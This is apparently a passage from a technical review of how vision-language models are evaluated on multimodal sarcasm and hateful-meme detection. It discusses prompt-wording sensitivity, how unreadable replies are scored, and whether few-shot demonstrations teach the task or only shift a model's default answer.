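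The 15 prompts used three formats: the label alone, the label with an optional explanation, and the label with optional formatted text. Differences between paraphrases in the same format accounted for 87% of the variance. Format may have mattered little because the label always came first, so nothing later in the reply could affect it.

Larger changes of format can affect answers more. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested ten models with 61 prompts on multiple-choice questions about images and videos. Open models were less accurate when the prompt was in a structured format such as JSON.

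In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared how 22 open models respond to paraphrased prompts and to prompts whose meaning has changed. A consistency score of 1 means that a model's answers always stay the same or change as they should, and 0 means that this happens no more often than chance. The average score was 0.78 when a question was turned into an instruction and 0.63 when it was made wordier. With two possible answers, 0.63 means giving the same answer about 82% of the time.

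Replacing a word with its opposite gave only 0.09. Models often failed to switch their answer when "Which animal has longer fur?" became "Which animal has shorter fur?" This makes the earlier test for a preference for "yes" harder to interpret, because a model that answers "yes" again when also asked "Is this caption sincere?" may have missed the reversal.

Part of the measured sensitivity may come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven language models with 12 prompt templates. They attribute much of the variation to rigid answer matching, which rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, and to scoring by token probabilities. Weng and colleagues' figures rely on token probabilities, so the models' written answers may vary less.

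### Four questions about the same posts

Chen and colleagues studied reframing directly. Besides the yes-or-no task described earlier, they gave their 12 open models three others on the same 2,409 posts from MMSD2.0:

- Classify the post as sarcastic, non-sarcastic or neutral.
- Score from 0 to 1 how well the post supports a sarcastic reading.
- Score from 0 to 1 how well it supports a literal reading.

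Each task had three paraphrases, and the team used the majority answer. To compare the scores with the dataset's labels, the team treated a post as sarcastic if its sarcastic reading scored above 0.5 or its literal reading scored below 0.5.

Qwen2-VL-7B was 70.53% accurate on the yes-or-no question, 44.13% when it scored the sarcastic reading, and 56.99% when it scored the literal one. The last two figures are close to the shares of sarcastic posts (43.05%) and other posts (56.95%) because the model gave nearly every post a high score for both readings. The table shows how often answers from six of the models counted as "sarcastic".

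| Model | Yes-or-no question | Scoring the sarcastic reading | Scoring the literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46% | 99% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 16% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38% | 63% | 11% |
| InternVL2-76B | 46% | 52% | 22% |
| InternVL2-8B | 100% | 72% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11% | 4% | 95% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models strongly favour whichever perspective the prompt assigns. Llama-3.2-11B did the opposite because it gave low scores to both readings. Some of these results could therefore reflect a tendency to give high or low scores rather than a preference for a perspective.

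Failure on one prompt is not enough to rule out an ability. InternVL2-8B answered "sarcastic" to every post in the yes-or-no task, but when it scored the literal reading, its accuracy was 63.9% and its balanced accuracy was about 61%. The scores therefore contained some information about the labels that was missing from the yes-or-no answers.

The team also labelled each post by whichever reading scored higher. This lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 70.5% to 60.4%, but raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's from 52.8% to 65.0%. Which of the two models is more accurate therefore depends on the method.

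### What "neutral" does to the score

Adding "neutral" as an option seems to have hardly affected Qwen2-VL-7B. Its reported accuracy of 71.41% covers only 934 of the 2,409 posts, because Chen and colleagues left out those whose majority answer was "neutral" and those with no majority. The model called 933 of the remaining posts sarcastic and one non-sarcastic, so its accuracy is almost exactly the share of those posts that are labelled sarcastic.

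The result depends on how the other 1,475 posts count:

| Treatment of the 1,475 posts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Left out | 71.4% |
| Counted as wrong | 27.7% |
| Counted as "not sarcastic" | 73.5% |

About three-quarters of the 1,475 posts are labelled "not sarcastic". The model seems to have used "neutral" mostly for posts it would otherwise have called "non-sarcastic", rather than for posts that could be read either way.

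The 12 models never all labelled the same post neutral. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that neutral posts depend on context and are hard to detect reliably. But LLaVA-1.5-13B gave a definite label to all but five posts, so all 12 models could have agreed on "neutral" for at most five. Comparing pairs of models that often used "neutral" would better test whether models treat the same posts as ambiguous.

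### Consistency across paraphrases

Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each model's answers to the three paraphrases agreed. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters were generally less consistent than those with more than 70 billion, although the small SmolVLM and Phi-3.5 did fairly well. Schmalfuss and colleagues also found that larger models within a family were more consistent. InternVL2's average consistency, which included tests with altered images, rose from 0.31 at 1 billion parameters to 0.71 at 40 billion. But models of similar size from different families differed widely.

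Agreement between paraphrases was lower for the two scoring tasks, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the more nuanced reasoning these tasks require. The agreement measure, alpha, may be partly responsible, because it can be low when a model gives nearly every post the same label, as several models did in these tasks. For example, if two paraphrases each lead a model to call 99% of posts sarcastic, but the exceptions are different posts, the answers agree on 98% of posts. Alpha is still about 0, because two sets of answers this lopsided would agree that often by chance.

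Consistent answers also aren't necessarily accurate. InternVL2-8B, for example, gave identical answers to the yes-or-no question. Alpha cannot be calculated when every answer is the same.

### Subjective posts or framed answers

Chen and colleagues argue that sarcasm is subjective and that a yes-or-no label is too rigid for it. They give the example of a post that compares Valentine's Day with car repair. Qwen2-VL-72B labelled the post non-sarcastic in the first task and neutral in the second, then generated plausible reasons for both a sarcastic and a literal reading. Chen and colleagues reason that if a model can justify several readings, the labels should allow more than one.

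The conclusion may be right, since readers do disagree about sarcasm, but this is weak evidence for it. A model asked to look for sarcasm can produce an argument for it even when no reader would see any. Qwen2-VL-7B scored both readings above the cut-off or close to it for at least 98% of the posts. But the two *PragMatch* annotators agreed on 77.5% of their captions, so it is unlikely that nearly every post is ambiguous.

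Votes from many readers would help separate the two explanations. Changes in a model's answers should be most common on posts that divide readers if they reflect real ambiguity, but about as common on posts that readers agree about if the framing is responsible. Evaluators could also apply the same framings to a factual question, such as whether a photo contains a dog. MMSD2.0 has no individual votes, and Chen and colleagues did not run a factual control.

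### Prompts in English and in the language of the meme

In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt language and the number of demonstrations together. They tested five open models and two closed ones on hateful-meme datasets in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested LLaVA-1.5 on MMSD.

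Each model received its instructions in English or in the meme's language, either zero-shot or one-shot. The one-shot prompts included one example per label, each with a short reason. Two native speakers chose examples typical of their language's memes. The table shows macro-F1 for three of the open models.

| Model and memes | Zero-shot, English prompt | Zero-shot, native prompt | One-shot, English prompt | One-shot, native prompt |
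|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM2-English, Arabic | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Arabic | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, German | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Arabic | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, German | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Italian | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

For Llama 4 Maverick on Italian memes, switching from an English to an Italian prompt lowered F1 by 0.11 in the zero-shot test but raised it by 0.08 in the one-shot test. The average effect is about −0.01, which makes it look as if language made no difference. Adding examples also lowered F1 with the English prompt but raised it with the Italian one. Because the effect of each factor depends on the other, which is called an interaction, an evaluator has to report all four scores.

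The German results show the same pattern but rest on very few memes. The published error rates and F1 scores for Llama 4 Maverick are consistent with a test of 19 memes, 11 of them hateful. With no examples, the model judged 7 of the 19 correctly with the English prompt and 10 with the German one. With examples, it judged 14 correctly with the English prompt and 11 with the German one. The better prompt language appears to switch when examples are added, but the difference is only three memes in each case.

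CogVLM2-English's drop from 0.53 to 0.09 on Arabic memes looks like a collapse in understanding, but response bias could produce it. If a share *b* of the memes is hateful, a model that calls every meme hateful gets

macro-F1 = *b* / (1 + *b*)

Only 13% of the memes in the full Arabic dataset are hateful, so a model that called every meme hateful would score 0.12, and one that called every meme harmless would score about 0.47. The rise from 0.09 to 0.49 with examples could therefore be mostly a switch from answering "hateful" by default to answering "harmless" by default.

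A second model, CogVLM2-Chinese, supports this explanation. With native zero-shot prompts, it had the same F1 as CogVLM2-English, to four decimal places, on the Arabic, Bengali, German and Italian memes. All four scores are close to what always answering "hateful" would give. However, Wang and colleagues also report that CogVLM2-English wrongly flagged 39% of harmless Arabic memes and missed 61% of hateful ones, which would give an F1 of about 0.44. The two sets of figures cannot both be right, and resolving the conflict would require the model's individual answers.

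Wang and colleagues conclude that native-language prompts and one-shot examples significantly improve detection. Their results support the claim about examples better than the claim about language. In the zero-shot tests, native prompts lowered the average F1 of five of the seven models. They raised it only for InstructBLIP, from 0.31 to 0.39, and for the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash, by less than 0.01.

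The team also machine-translated the captions into other languages and reported that F1 was highest with the original captions. One Arabic caption is an exaggerated complaint from a couple's argument, but its literal translation, "You made me hate girls", looks like hate speech. The images were unchanged, so text inside them stayed in the original language, and this mix of languages may also have lowered the scores.

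Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects of language on a larger Arabic test set. In *AHA-MEMES*, they asked three closed models to explain their verdicts in either English or Arabic. On 1,000 memes, the choice of language changed each model's macro-F1 by less than 0.02. This study varied the language of the explanation, whereas Wang and colleagues translated the whole prompt. It did not repeat the comparison with open models.

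They did give one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a single demonstration, which lowered its F1 from 0.64 to between 0.55 and 0.58, depending on how they chose the example. Wang and colleagues' one-shot prompts showed an example of each label, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Replies that a script cannot read

A script usually extracts the label from each reply, but it may fail if a model refuses to answer, omits the label or writes something like "It depends". An evaluator can exclude such replies, count them as wrong, assign a default label or ask again.

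Leaving out unreadable replies can raise or lower the score. If a share *u* of replies is unreadable and the model is right on a share *a* of the rest, its accuracy over all the posts lies between (1 − *u*) × *a*, if every unreadable reply is counted as wrong, and (1 − *u*) × *a* + *u*, if every one is counted as right.

When SmolVLM scored sarcastic readings, only 64% of the posts got a usable label, and its accuracy on those was 41%, so its accuracy over all the posts could be from 26% to 63%. Wang and colleagues also excluded invalid replies, but these made up less than 0.5% of the total, so excluding them could change accuracy by half a point at most.

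Missing replies matter most when they are not random. If a model refuses to judge the most offensive memes, excluding its refusals removes many of the hateful items from its test set. Models that refuse different memes are then scored on different items, and the one that refuses more may look better.

Chen and colleagues reduced the number of missing replies by asking again. Their prompt limited the explanation to 150 words, and if a reply was still too long, they lowered the limit in steps of ten. If that failed, they sampled tokens randomly and increased the randomness until they got a valid reply. This makes the results more complete, but the model no longer judges every post under the same conditions.

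Ismithdeen and colleagues checked their script by hand and found that, for InternVL2.5-38B, it extracted the same answer a person would have in 99.7% of cases. Reporting this kind of check and the number of unreadable replies per model would show readers how much the scoring could have affected the results.

### Reporting several prompts

Ismithdeen and colleagues' results show that comparing models on a single prompt can be misleading. On MMStar, a set of questions that require looking at an image, InternVL2.5-1B scored 50.0% with their simplest prompt and Llama-3.2-11B scored 49.7%. When they averaged each model's accuracy over the prompts, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth, Llama led by 49.2% to 43.6%.

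They found differences of up to 15% between prompts, but not all of the prompts were paraphrases. Some contained misleading hints, and one told the model to act as a careless student. A range over such prompts reflects both how sensitive the model is to wording and how readily it follows bad instructions. Similarly, if Chen and colleagues' four tasks were treated as one, Qwen2-VL-7B's scores would range from 44% to 71%, mostly because the questions differ. Evaluators should therefore report a range over paraphrases and score reframed questions separately.

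A range would also help readers judge small leads. The margins of error discussed earlier account for the choice of posts but not the wording of the prompt. InstructBLIP's four-point lead over Gemma3 on MMSD2.0 might hold on a new sample of posts but disappear with a new paraphrase of the prompt. If both models answered the same ten paraphrases, readers could count how many times InstructBLIP was ahead.

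The evaluator should choose the prompt paraphrases before seeing any results, since picking the best one afterwards inflates the score. The gap between the best and worst prompt also tends to grow with the number of prompts tried, so the individual scores or their standard deviation are easier to compare between studies than this gap.

Averaging a model's probabilities over several prompts can improve them. Weng and colleagues measured this with negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives the correct labels higher probabilities. The average of 15 prompts beat the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Averaging three prompts typically achieved 60% of the improvement that averaging 15 made over a middling single prompt. But on one of the two datasets, the 15-prompt average did worse for five of the seven models than a baseline that gave every item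 the same probability, based on how common unsafe content was in the other dataset.

Labelled examples change whether a single prompt or an average over several prompts works best. Weng and colleagues used one dataset's training labels to choose a single prompt and adjust its probabilities. They adjusted the average over 15 prompts in the same way. The single prompt did better for all seven models on new items from that dataset, but the average did better for six of the seven on the other dataset. A prompt tuned on MMSD2.0 may likewise lose its advantage on SarcNet.

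## What few-shot examples change

Labelled examples can also go into the prompt itself, as demonstrations. Take a prompt with three solved posts: the traffic jam (Yes), the badly parked car (Yes) and the child's birthday (No). A model could pick up four kinds of information from it:

- **The answer format.** Every answer is a single word.
- **The label frequencies.** Two of the three posts are sarcastic, so "Yes" is a common answer.
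- **The meaning of the label.** Mock praise for a stranger's parking gets a "Yes", so the label covers mild mockery as well as harsh insults.
- **The link between image, caption and label.** "I love the traffic in this city so much" is sarcastic because the photo shows a jam.

Few-shot examples teach the task only through the meaning of the label and its link to the image and caption, but their format and label frequencies can also raise accuracy. When a model stops writing "It depends", the script can score more of its answers. On SarcNet, a model that switches from answering "No" to everything to answering "Yes" to everything gains 12 points. A higher score with few-shot examples is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about sarcasm.

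### Copying and formatting

In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used questions about photos to test what open models learn from demonstrations. The demonstrations came either from the same dataset as the test questions or from a different dataset with the same kind of task. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with the number of demonstrations when they came from the same dataset, but rose little or not at all when they came from the other one. A model that was learning how to answer questions about photos should have benefited from both.

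Huang and colleagues also found cases in which a model copied an answer from a demonstration. They mention a related shortcut, majority voting, in which a model gives the most common answer among the demonstrations, but they rely on earlier studies for this and did not measure it themselves.

Much of the benefit of few-shot examples may come from showing the model the answer format. The script accepted only exact matches, so a correct two-word answer counted as wrong if the dataset's answer had one word. Examples from the same dataset show the expected length.

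The results for newer models fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues compared each model's zero-shot accuracy with its best accuracy using one, two, four or eight demonstrations. On OK-VQA, which they scored by matching text, 10 of 12 models did better with demonstrations. On A-OKVQA, where GPT-4o mini judged the answers, only 3 of 14 did, even though picking the best of four results favours the demonstrations. Llama-3.2-11B gained 21 and 24 points on the two datasets scored by text matching, but at most 1.3 points on the three scored by a judge. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

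Examples from the same dataset no longer had an advantage for the newer models. Some of these models did better with examples from the other dataset, although most still did not exceed their zero-shot scores.

### Text and images within a demonstration

A model can learn from demonstrations how captions relate to images only if it uses both the image and the caption in each one. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) tested seven open models on captioning photos after showing them similar photos with captions. Replacing the photos in the demonstrations with black rectangles made little difference to most models' performance, and both versions of InstructBLIP did better on two of the three datasets.

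This is less serious than it sounds. The captions of similar photos are good hints for captioning a new photo, so a model had little need to look at the similar photos themselves. In sarcasm detection, the caption of one post is almost no help in predicting the label of another.

Dos Santos and colleagues also measured how much attention the models gave to each part of the prompt. They conclude that the models rely mainly on text, but the pattern varied by model. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave gave little attention to the demonstration images and more to their captions. InstructBLIP with the Vicuna language model did the opposite, and LLaVA-1.5 ignored the captions in the demonstrations.

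The effect of demonstrations differed most clearly by type of training. OpenFlamingo and Idefics2, trained on documents that mix several images with text, generally improved as the number of demonstrations grew. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, trained on single images paired with text, got worse, and LLaVA-1.5's captioning score fell to zero with eight or more demonstrations. Such a model may fail a few-shot test because it can't process several images, regardless of its ability at the task.

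In *TwinICL*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse models perform when a prompt shows images instead of describing them in text. They built 38 tasks from sequences of simple shapes, such as returning the second shape of five. Each prompt had two versions, one naming the shapes and one showing them in pictures, with the same demonstrations, question and answer. The models had to work out the rule from the demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the six open models, from the recent Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, averaged 20 points lower on pictures than on text.

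Some of this gap has nothing to do with learning from examples. When Xue and colleagues stated the rule and gave no demonstrations, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 98% on the text version of five tasks and 45% on the pictures. With the rule still stated, they then added demonstrations:

| Prompt for the picture version | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 45% | 81% |
| Rule and 16 pictures without answers | 55% | 66% |
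| Rule and 16 pictures with answers | 70% | 93% |
| 16 pictures with answers, no rule | 38% | 59% |

Sarcasm prompts state the question, so they most resemble the third row. In that row, the answers in the demonstrations helped both models, even though the prompt already gave the rule. The extra images alone helped one model and hurt the other. A few-shot score can therefore combine a benefit from the answers with harm from the added images. Rows of clean shapes are much simpler than social media photos, so the effects may differ in size for those photos.

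### Evidence that larger models do learn

Two papers from October 2026 make a stronger case for learning. The first, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, is by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), a Princeton team separate from the two other Wang teams discussed above. They studied what happens when a picture contradicts a model's expectations, which they call training priors. For example, a model shown a peacock edited to have three legs may answer that it has two, because birds usually do. They tested five tasks, such as counting legs and naming the shape of a road sign, with both ordinary and edited pictures.

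With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on the edited pictures but only 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose by 15.1 points on the edited pictures and fell by 1.6 on the ordinary ones. This suggests that the demonstrations taught more than the answer format, since learning the format alone should raise accuracy about equally on both kinds of picture. The ordinary pictures left less room for improvement, but the smaller model still had about 13 points to gain there and did not improve.

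The model evidently needed to see pictures together with the right kind of answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced the pictures in the counting demonstrations with blank images but kept the odd answers, accuracy was 28%, compared with 32% without demonstrations and 54% with the real pictures. Demonstrations about the colours of animals gave only 35%. The original demonstrations mixed ordinary and edited pictures, so a model might also have learned to expect odd answers. A small loss on ordinary pictures fits this idea. When counting legs, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 7 points on ordinary animals while gaining 33 on edited ones.

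The effect of few-shot examples depended heavily on model size. In a test on simple drawings, models received 32 demonstrations with the answers shuffled among the images. Qwen3-VL-235B dropped from 81.1% to 57.5%, which suggests that it used the false examples. The 2-billion-parameter version barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%, and seems not to have used the link between images and answers at all.

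Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Watch and Learn*, used TrueMICL, a set of tasks that a model can solve only by working out a rule from the demonstration images. Their results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with a general instruction that gave no hint of the rule, were:

| Demonstrations | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| Answers shuffled | 38.2% | 35.7% |
| Images shuffled | 37.7% | 36.1% |
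| From a different rule | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| None | 32.2% | 32.4% |

Two correct demonstrations raised accuracy by 25 points, and shuffling their answers removed 19 of those points. The remaining 6 must come from something that shuffling doesn't change, such as the format or the list of possible answers. This split is rough, because wrong examples can also mislead a model. For example, demonstrations of a different rule lowered accuracy far below the zero-shot score.

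The model clearly used the image-answer pairs, but poorly. On two of the tasks, it scored almost 100% when it first turned the pictures into text, but only 44.8% when it had to learn from the pictures directly. Shabtay and colleagues attribute this to a lack of suitable training. They fine-tuned the model on 23,578 synthetic examples whose rules never appeared in the text, which raised its average accuracy on 11 tasks from 62.3% to 77.4%.

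### Which side the evidence favours

The sceptical and optimistic results conflict less than they appear to. Huang and colleagues mostly tested questions that a model can understand and often answer without examples. The two October papers used newer models and tested cases where examples add information, either because the rule is missing from the prompt or because the model's expectations are wrong. Demonstrations can therefore teach large recent models about a visual task, but a higher score alone does not show that they have done so.

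Wang and colleagues conclude that few-shot examples can bring out only abilities that a model already has. Examples did not reliably help Qwen3-VL-32B count between 8 and 16 shapes, even though the pictures contained no misleading animals.

Sarcasm detection falls between the two kinds of task. A model can understand the question "Is this caption sarcastic?" without examples, but examples could show it what a particular group of annotators counted as sarcastic. None of these studies tested sarcasm, and the closest evidence, from hateful memes, is mixed. One example per label raised many scores, but a single example lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's.

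### What one example did to seven models

Basnet and colleagues tested few-shot examples on sarcasm detection, and the accuracies are below. For comparison, always answering "yes" gives 56% on SarcNet and 47% on MMSD2.0, and always answering "no" gives 44% and 53%.

| | SarcNet, zero-shot | SarcNet, one-shot | SarcNet, few-shot | MMSD2.0, zero-shot | MMSD2.0, one-shot | MMSD2.0, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
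| Gemma3 | 66% | 67% | – | 60% | 73% | – |
| InstructBLIP | 67% | – | 66% | 64% | 63% | 63% |
| PaliGemma | 57% | 57% | 55% | 56% | 57% | 48% |
| Qwen-VL | 43% | 58% | 59% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| OpenFlamingo | 43% | 64% | 56% | 52% | 47% | 49% |
| LLaVA | 57% | 56% | 43% | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| BLIP2 | 43% | 43% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 53% |

In Basnet and colleagues' tests, a single example raised accuracy on SarcNet by 21 points for OpenFlamingo and 15 points for Qwen-VL, and accuracy on MMSD2.0 by 13 points for Gemma3. They still conclude that more examples do not improve sarcasm detection. They suggest that a few examples can't convey the world knowledge that irony requires, and may just add noise.

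Much of this change in scores seems to come from models switching their default answer. A model that switches from always "no" to always "yes" gains 12 points on SarcNet and loses 5 on MMSD2.0. With one example, OpenFlamingo lost 5 points on MMSD2.0 and ended exactly at the always-"yes" score. The same switch would account for 12 of the 21 points it gained on SarcNet. The other nine may reflect some real ability, since its SarcNet score of 64% is well above what either constant answer would get.

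LLaVA apparently switched the other way. With several examples, it lost 14 points on SarcNet and gained 5 on MMSD2.0. A model that went from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would lose 12 and gain 5. Someone who saw only the MMSD2.0 results might conclude that the examples had helped LLaVA.

If a model behaves the same way on both datasets, their different base rates (56.2% in SarcNet and 47.3% in MMSD2.0) allow a rough correction for these defaults. Balanced accuracy is what the model would score at a base rate of 50%, which is 0.3 × 56.2% + 0.7 × 47.3%. So

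balanced accuracy ≈ 0.3 × accuracy on SarcNet + 0.7 × accuracy on MMSD2.0

| | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 65% | – | 64% |
| Gemma3 | 62% | 71% | – |
| PaliGemma | 56% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen-VL | 49% | 53% | 53% |
| OpenFlamingo | 49% | 52% | 51% |
| LLaVA | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| BLIP2 | 50% | 49% | 50% |

This estimate assumes that a model behaves the same way on both datasets, which is doubtful for some models. OpenFlamingo's one-shot scores on the two datasets differ by 17 points, and the difference in base rates can explain at most 9 of them, so it must have behaved differently on each. A model that always answered "yes" on SarcNet and "no" on MMSD2.0 would reach 54% by this formula, so an estimate of 54% or lower is not evidence that a model can detect sarcasm.

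After this correction, Gemma3 is the only model that clearly benefited from an example. It gained 13 points on MMSD2.0, where switching from one constant answer to the other would add only 5, but it gained just 1 point on SarcNet. The "not sarcastic" examples came from MMSD2.0, so Gemma3 may have learned something about that dataset's posts rather than about sarcasm. PaliGemma is the only model that clearly did worse with several examples.

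Basnet and colleagues' conclusion is therefore right in a narrow sense, because none of the models they tested with several examples did clearly better than with one or none. But BLIP2 and InstructBLIP received examples without images, and Gemma3 received at most one example. The other four models saw several captioned images, but only PaliGemma had shown clear signs of detecting sarcasm without examples, so the study provides little evidence about how examples affect a capable model.

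Demonstrations can also change how many replies the script is able to read, so a model's zero-shot and one-shot scores may cover different posts.

### How the design gave the label away

Basnet and colleagues took their sarcastic examples from the explanation dataset of Desai and colleagues, which came with written explanations of the sarcasm. Their other examples came from MMSD2.0, which has no explanations, so these presumably had none. These differences gave the models at least two shortcuts.

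If every example with an explanation has the answer "Yes" and every example without one has "No", a model can learn to base its answer on whether an explanation is present. The post to be judged never has one, so the model would answer "No". This might be why LLaVA switched to "no" with several examples, though nobody has tested it.

The captions also differ in style. Qin and colleagues removed hashtags and emoji words from MMSD2.0, but the explanation dataset kept at least some hashtags. A model could take hashtags as the sign of sarcasm and answer "No" for every MMSD2.0 test post, since none has a hashtag.

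The examples also conflicted with the instructions. The instructions called for a plain rewording of the caption after a "Yes", but the examples contained an explanation of the joke. Huang and colleagues found that models usually did better when examples had the same form as the expected reply.

These problems would be removed if both kinds of example came from one dataset and either both or neither had explanations. An explanation is as easy to write for the sincere birthday post as for the parking post.

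Basnet and colleagues did not test Gemma 3 with several examples because, they write, more than one would exceed its context window, the maximum length of its input. This reason is doubtful. Google lists a window of 128,000 tokens for the 27-billion-parameter model they used, and Gemma 3 represents an image with 256 tokens, so three captioned examples would take up perhaps 2% of the window. The obstacle was more likely memory or a software setting. The missing result matters because Gemma 3 was the only model that clearly gained from an example.

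### Labels that look like noise

Even well-designed demonstrations may teach little if their labels are inconsistent. For example, two nearly identical posts might both praise the weather above a photo of drizzle. If most readers of the first post are strict about what counts as sarcasm and most readers of the second are lenient, a majority vote could label the first sincere and the second sarcastic. If both posts then appear as demonstrations, nothing in them explains why their labels differ.

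*Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) studied few-shot prompting with six text-only models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini. The models labelled the emotions or moral values expressed in short texts, with 45 demonstrations in each prompt. The researchers first gave the demonstration texts random labels, to find out how a model answers when it has to rely on its own expectations. They then kept the same texts in the same order but used the real labels, either from one annotator or from the majority.

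The models' priors strongly influenced their predictions. The closer a model's prior was to an annotator's labels, the better the model predicted that annotator after seeing real examples. Models predicted the majority labels less well than those of most individual annotators, placing the majority at the 22nd percentile on average. Adding real labels to the prompt also improved predictions of the majority less than average.

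One annotator habitually chose the "authority" label when a text mentioned an authority figure. All six models got better at predicting when this annotator would use the label once the prompt included the annotator's own labels. GPT-4o mini's F1 for the label rose from 0.23 to 0.40. Models can apparently learn one person's standard if it is consistent, even when they struggle with an average of several people's standards.

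Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that combining annotators' votes creates inconsistencies that models treat as noise. Their evidence is correlational, and each group of annotators shared only 71 to 100 test texts. A smaller classifier trained on the majority labels also beat every prompted model, so those labels must contain a learnable pattern. Forty-five examples may be too few to show it.

Sarcasm datasets probably have the same problem. The two annotators of *PragMatch* rejected 28.5% of the captions that MMSD2.0 labels sarcastic. If that rate is typical, a prompt with three sarcastic examples from MMSD2.0 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.715³) of including at least one that the annotators would call sincere.

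Research since then has moved towards predicting individual annotators' judgements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which systems predicted either the distribution of annotators' labels or the label a particular annotator chose. In one of its four datasets, annotators rated how sarcastic a reply was on a scale from 1 to 6. In one example, someone answers Steve's "hi!" with "hi", which two annotators rated 1, one rated 2 and one rated 3. In another dataset, annotators judged whether replies to social media posts were ironic.

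Demonstrations suit this task well because an annotator's earlier labels can serve as the examples. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a system built on this idea. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models could predict individual annotators' labels effectively from examples, and that combining the predictions for all annotators into soft labels gave results competitive with other methods. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) instead uses language models to find and correct mistakes in subjective labels.

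The competition's datasets contain only text. Trying the same approach on captioned photos would require a sarcasm dataset that records who gave each label, and MMSD2.0 does not record this.

### Telling learning from a shifted default

When demonstrations raise a model's accuracy, the model may have learned how images, captions and labels relate, or it may only have changed its default answer. Several quick checks can help distinguish the two, and the table shows the result to expect from each check in either case.

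| Check | If the model learned the task | If only its default changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels among the demonstrations | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
| Swap the demonstrations' images | The gain shrinks | The gain remains |
| Reorder the demonstrations | Few answers change | The share of "yes" answers may move |
| Change the mix of "yes" and "no" examples | Few answers change | The share of "yes" answers follows the mix |
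| Compare AUROC with and without demonstrations | It rises | It stays about the same |

Shuffling the example labels is a useful test only when the prompt has enough examples. With one "Yes" and one "No" example, a random shuffle leaves both labels correct half the time, so reversing them is a better test. The test also needs a capable model, since Qwen3-VL-2B ignored shuffled labels while the largest version followed them. A model that ignores the labels may still have gained from the examples' format.

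Replacing images with blank ones tests whether the model needs pictures at all, but blank images are unusual input. Swapping photos between demonstrations keeps the input ordinary and breaks only the link between each photo and its caption. If the few-shot gain remains when, for example, a caption about traffic appears with a birthday photo, the model didn't learn from that link.

In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef show that the order of few-shot examples can affect both a model's answers and its accuracy. Llama 3.2 Vision had to decide whether a photo supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open, using a prompt with one example of each answer. With the "contradiction" example first, the model gave that answer in 27% of cases and its accuracy was 47%. With the same wording but that example last, these figures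 fell to 8% and 42%.

Adding examples changed the model's default answer again. Without examples, 33% of the model's answers were that the photo left the statement open. With six examples, two for each answer, this share rose to 80% and accuracy fell from 44.5% to 35%. Balanced examples therefore do not guarantee balanced answers. Pitta and colleagues ran each condition once and tried only one order of the six examples, so a different selection or order might have changed the result.

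Any single set of demonstrations may be unusually good or bad, so Wang and colleagues used ten different sets for each task and number of demonstrations. When Qwen3-VL-32B counted legs after 16 demonstrations, its accuracy averaged 53.7%, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points between sets. Some of that variation comes from random token sampling. The average of ten sets has a standard error of about 4.6 points (14.6 / √10), so the gain of 20.7 points over the zero-shot score is well established. With only one set, the measured gain could easily have been 6 points or 35.

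Basnet and colleagues chose their examples at random but report one accuracy for each setting. They do not say whether each test post had its own example or all the posts shared one. With separate examples, the effect of chance would largely average out over 3,000 posts, but if all the posts shared one, Gemma3's gain of 13 points might partly reflect a lucky choice.

If the demonstrations only make "Yes" more likely, they raise every post's score by a similar amount and do not change the ranking, so AUROC stays the same. Such a shift could greatly improve the accuracy of a model like Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which nearly always answered "No" on *PragMatch*, without making it any better at telling sarcastic posts from sincere ones.

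Pairs of examples with the same caption but different photos, suggested earlier as a stricter test, would also make good demonstrations. If "wow. what a great view!" appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", the difference in labels can only come from the photos.

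## Asking for reasoning before the answer

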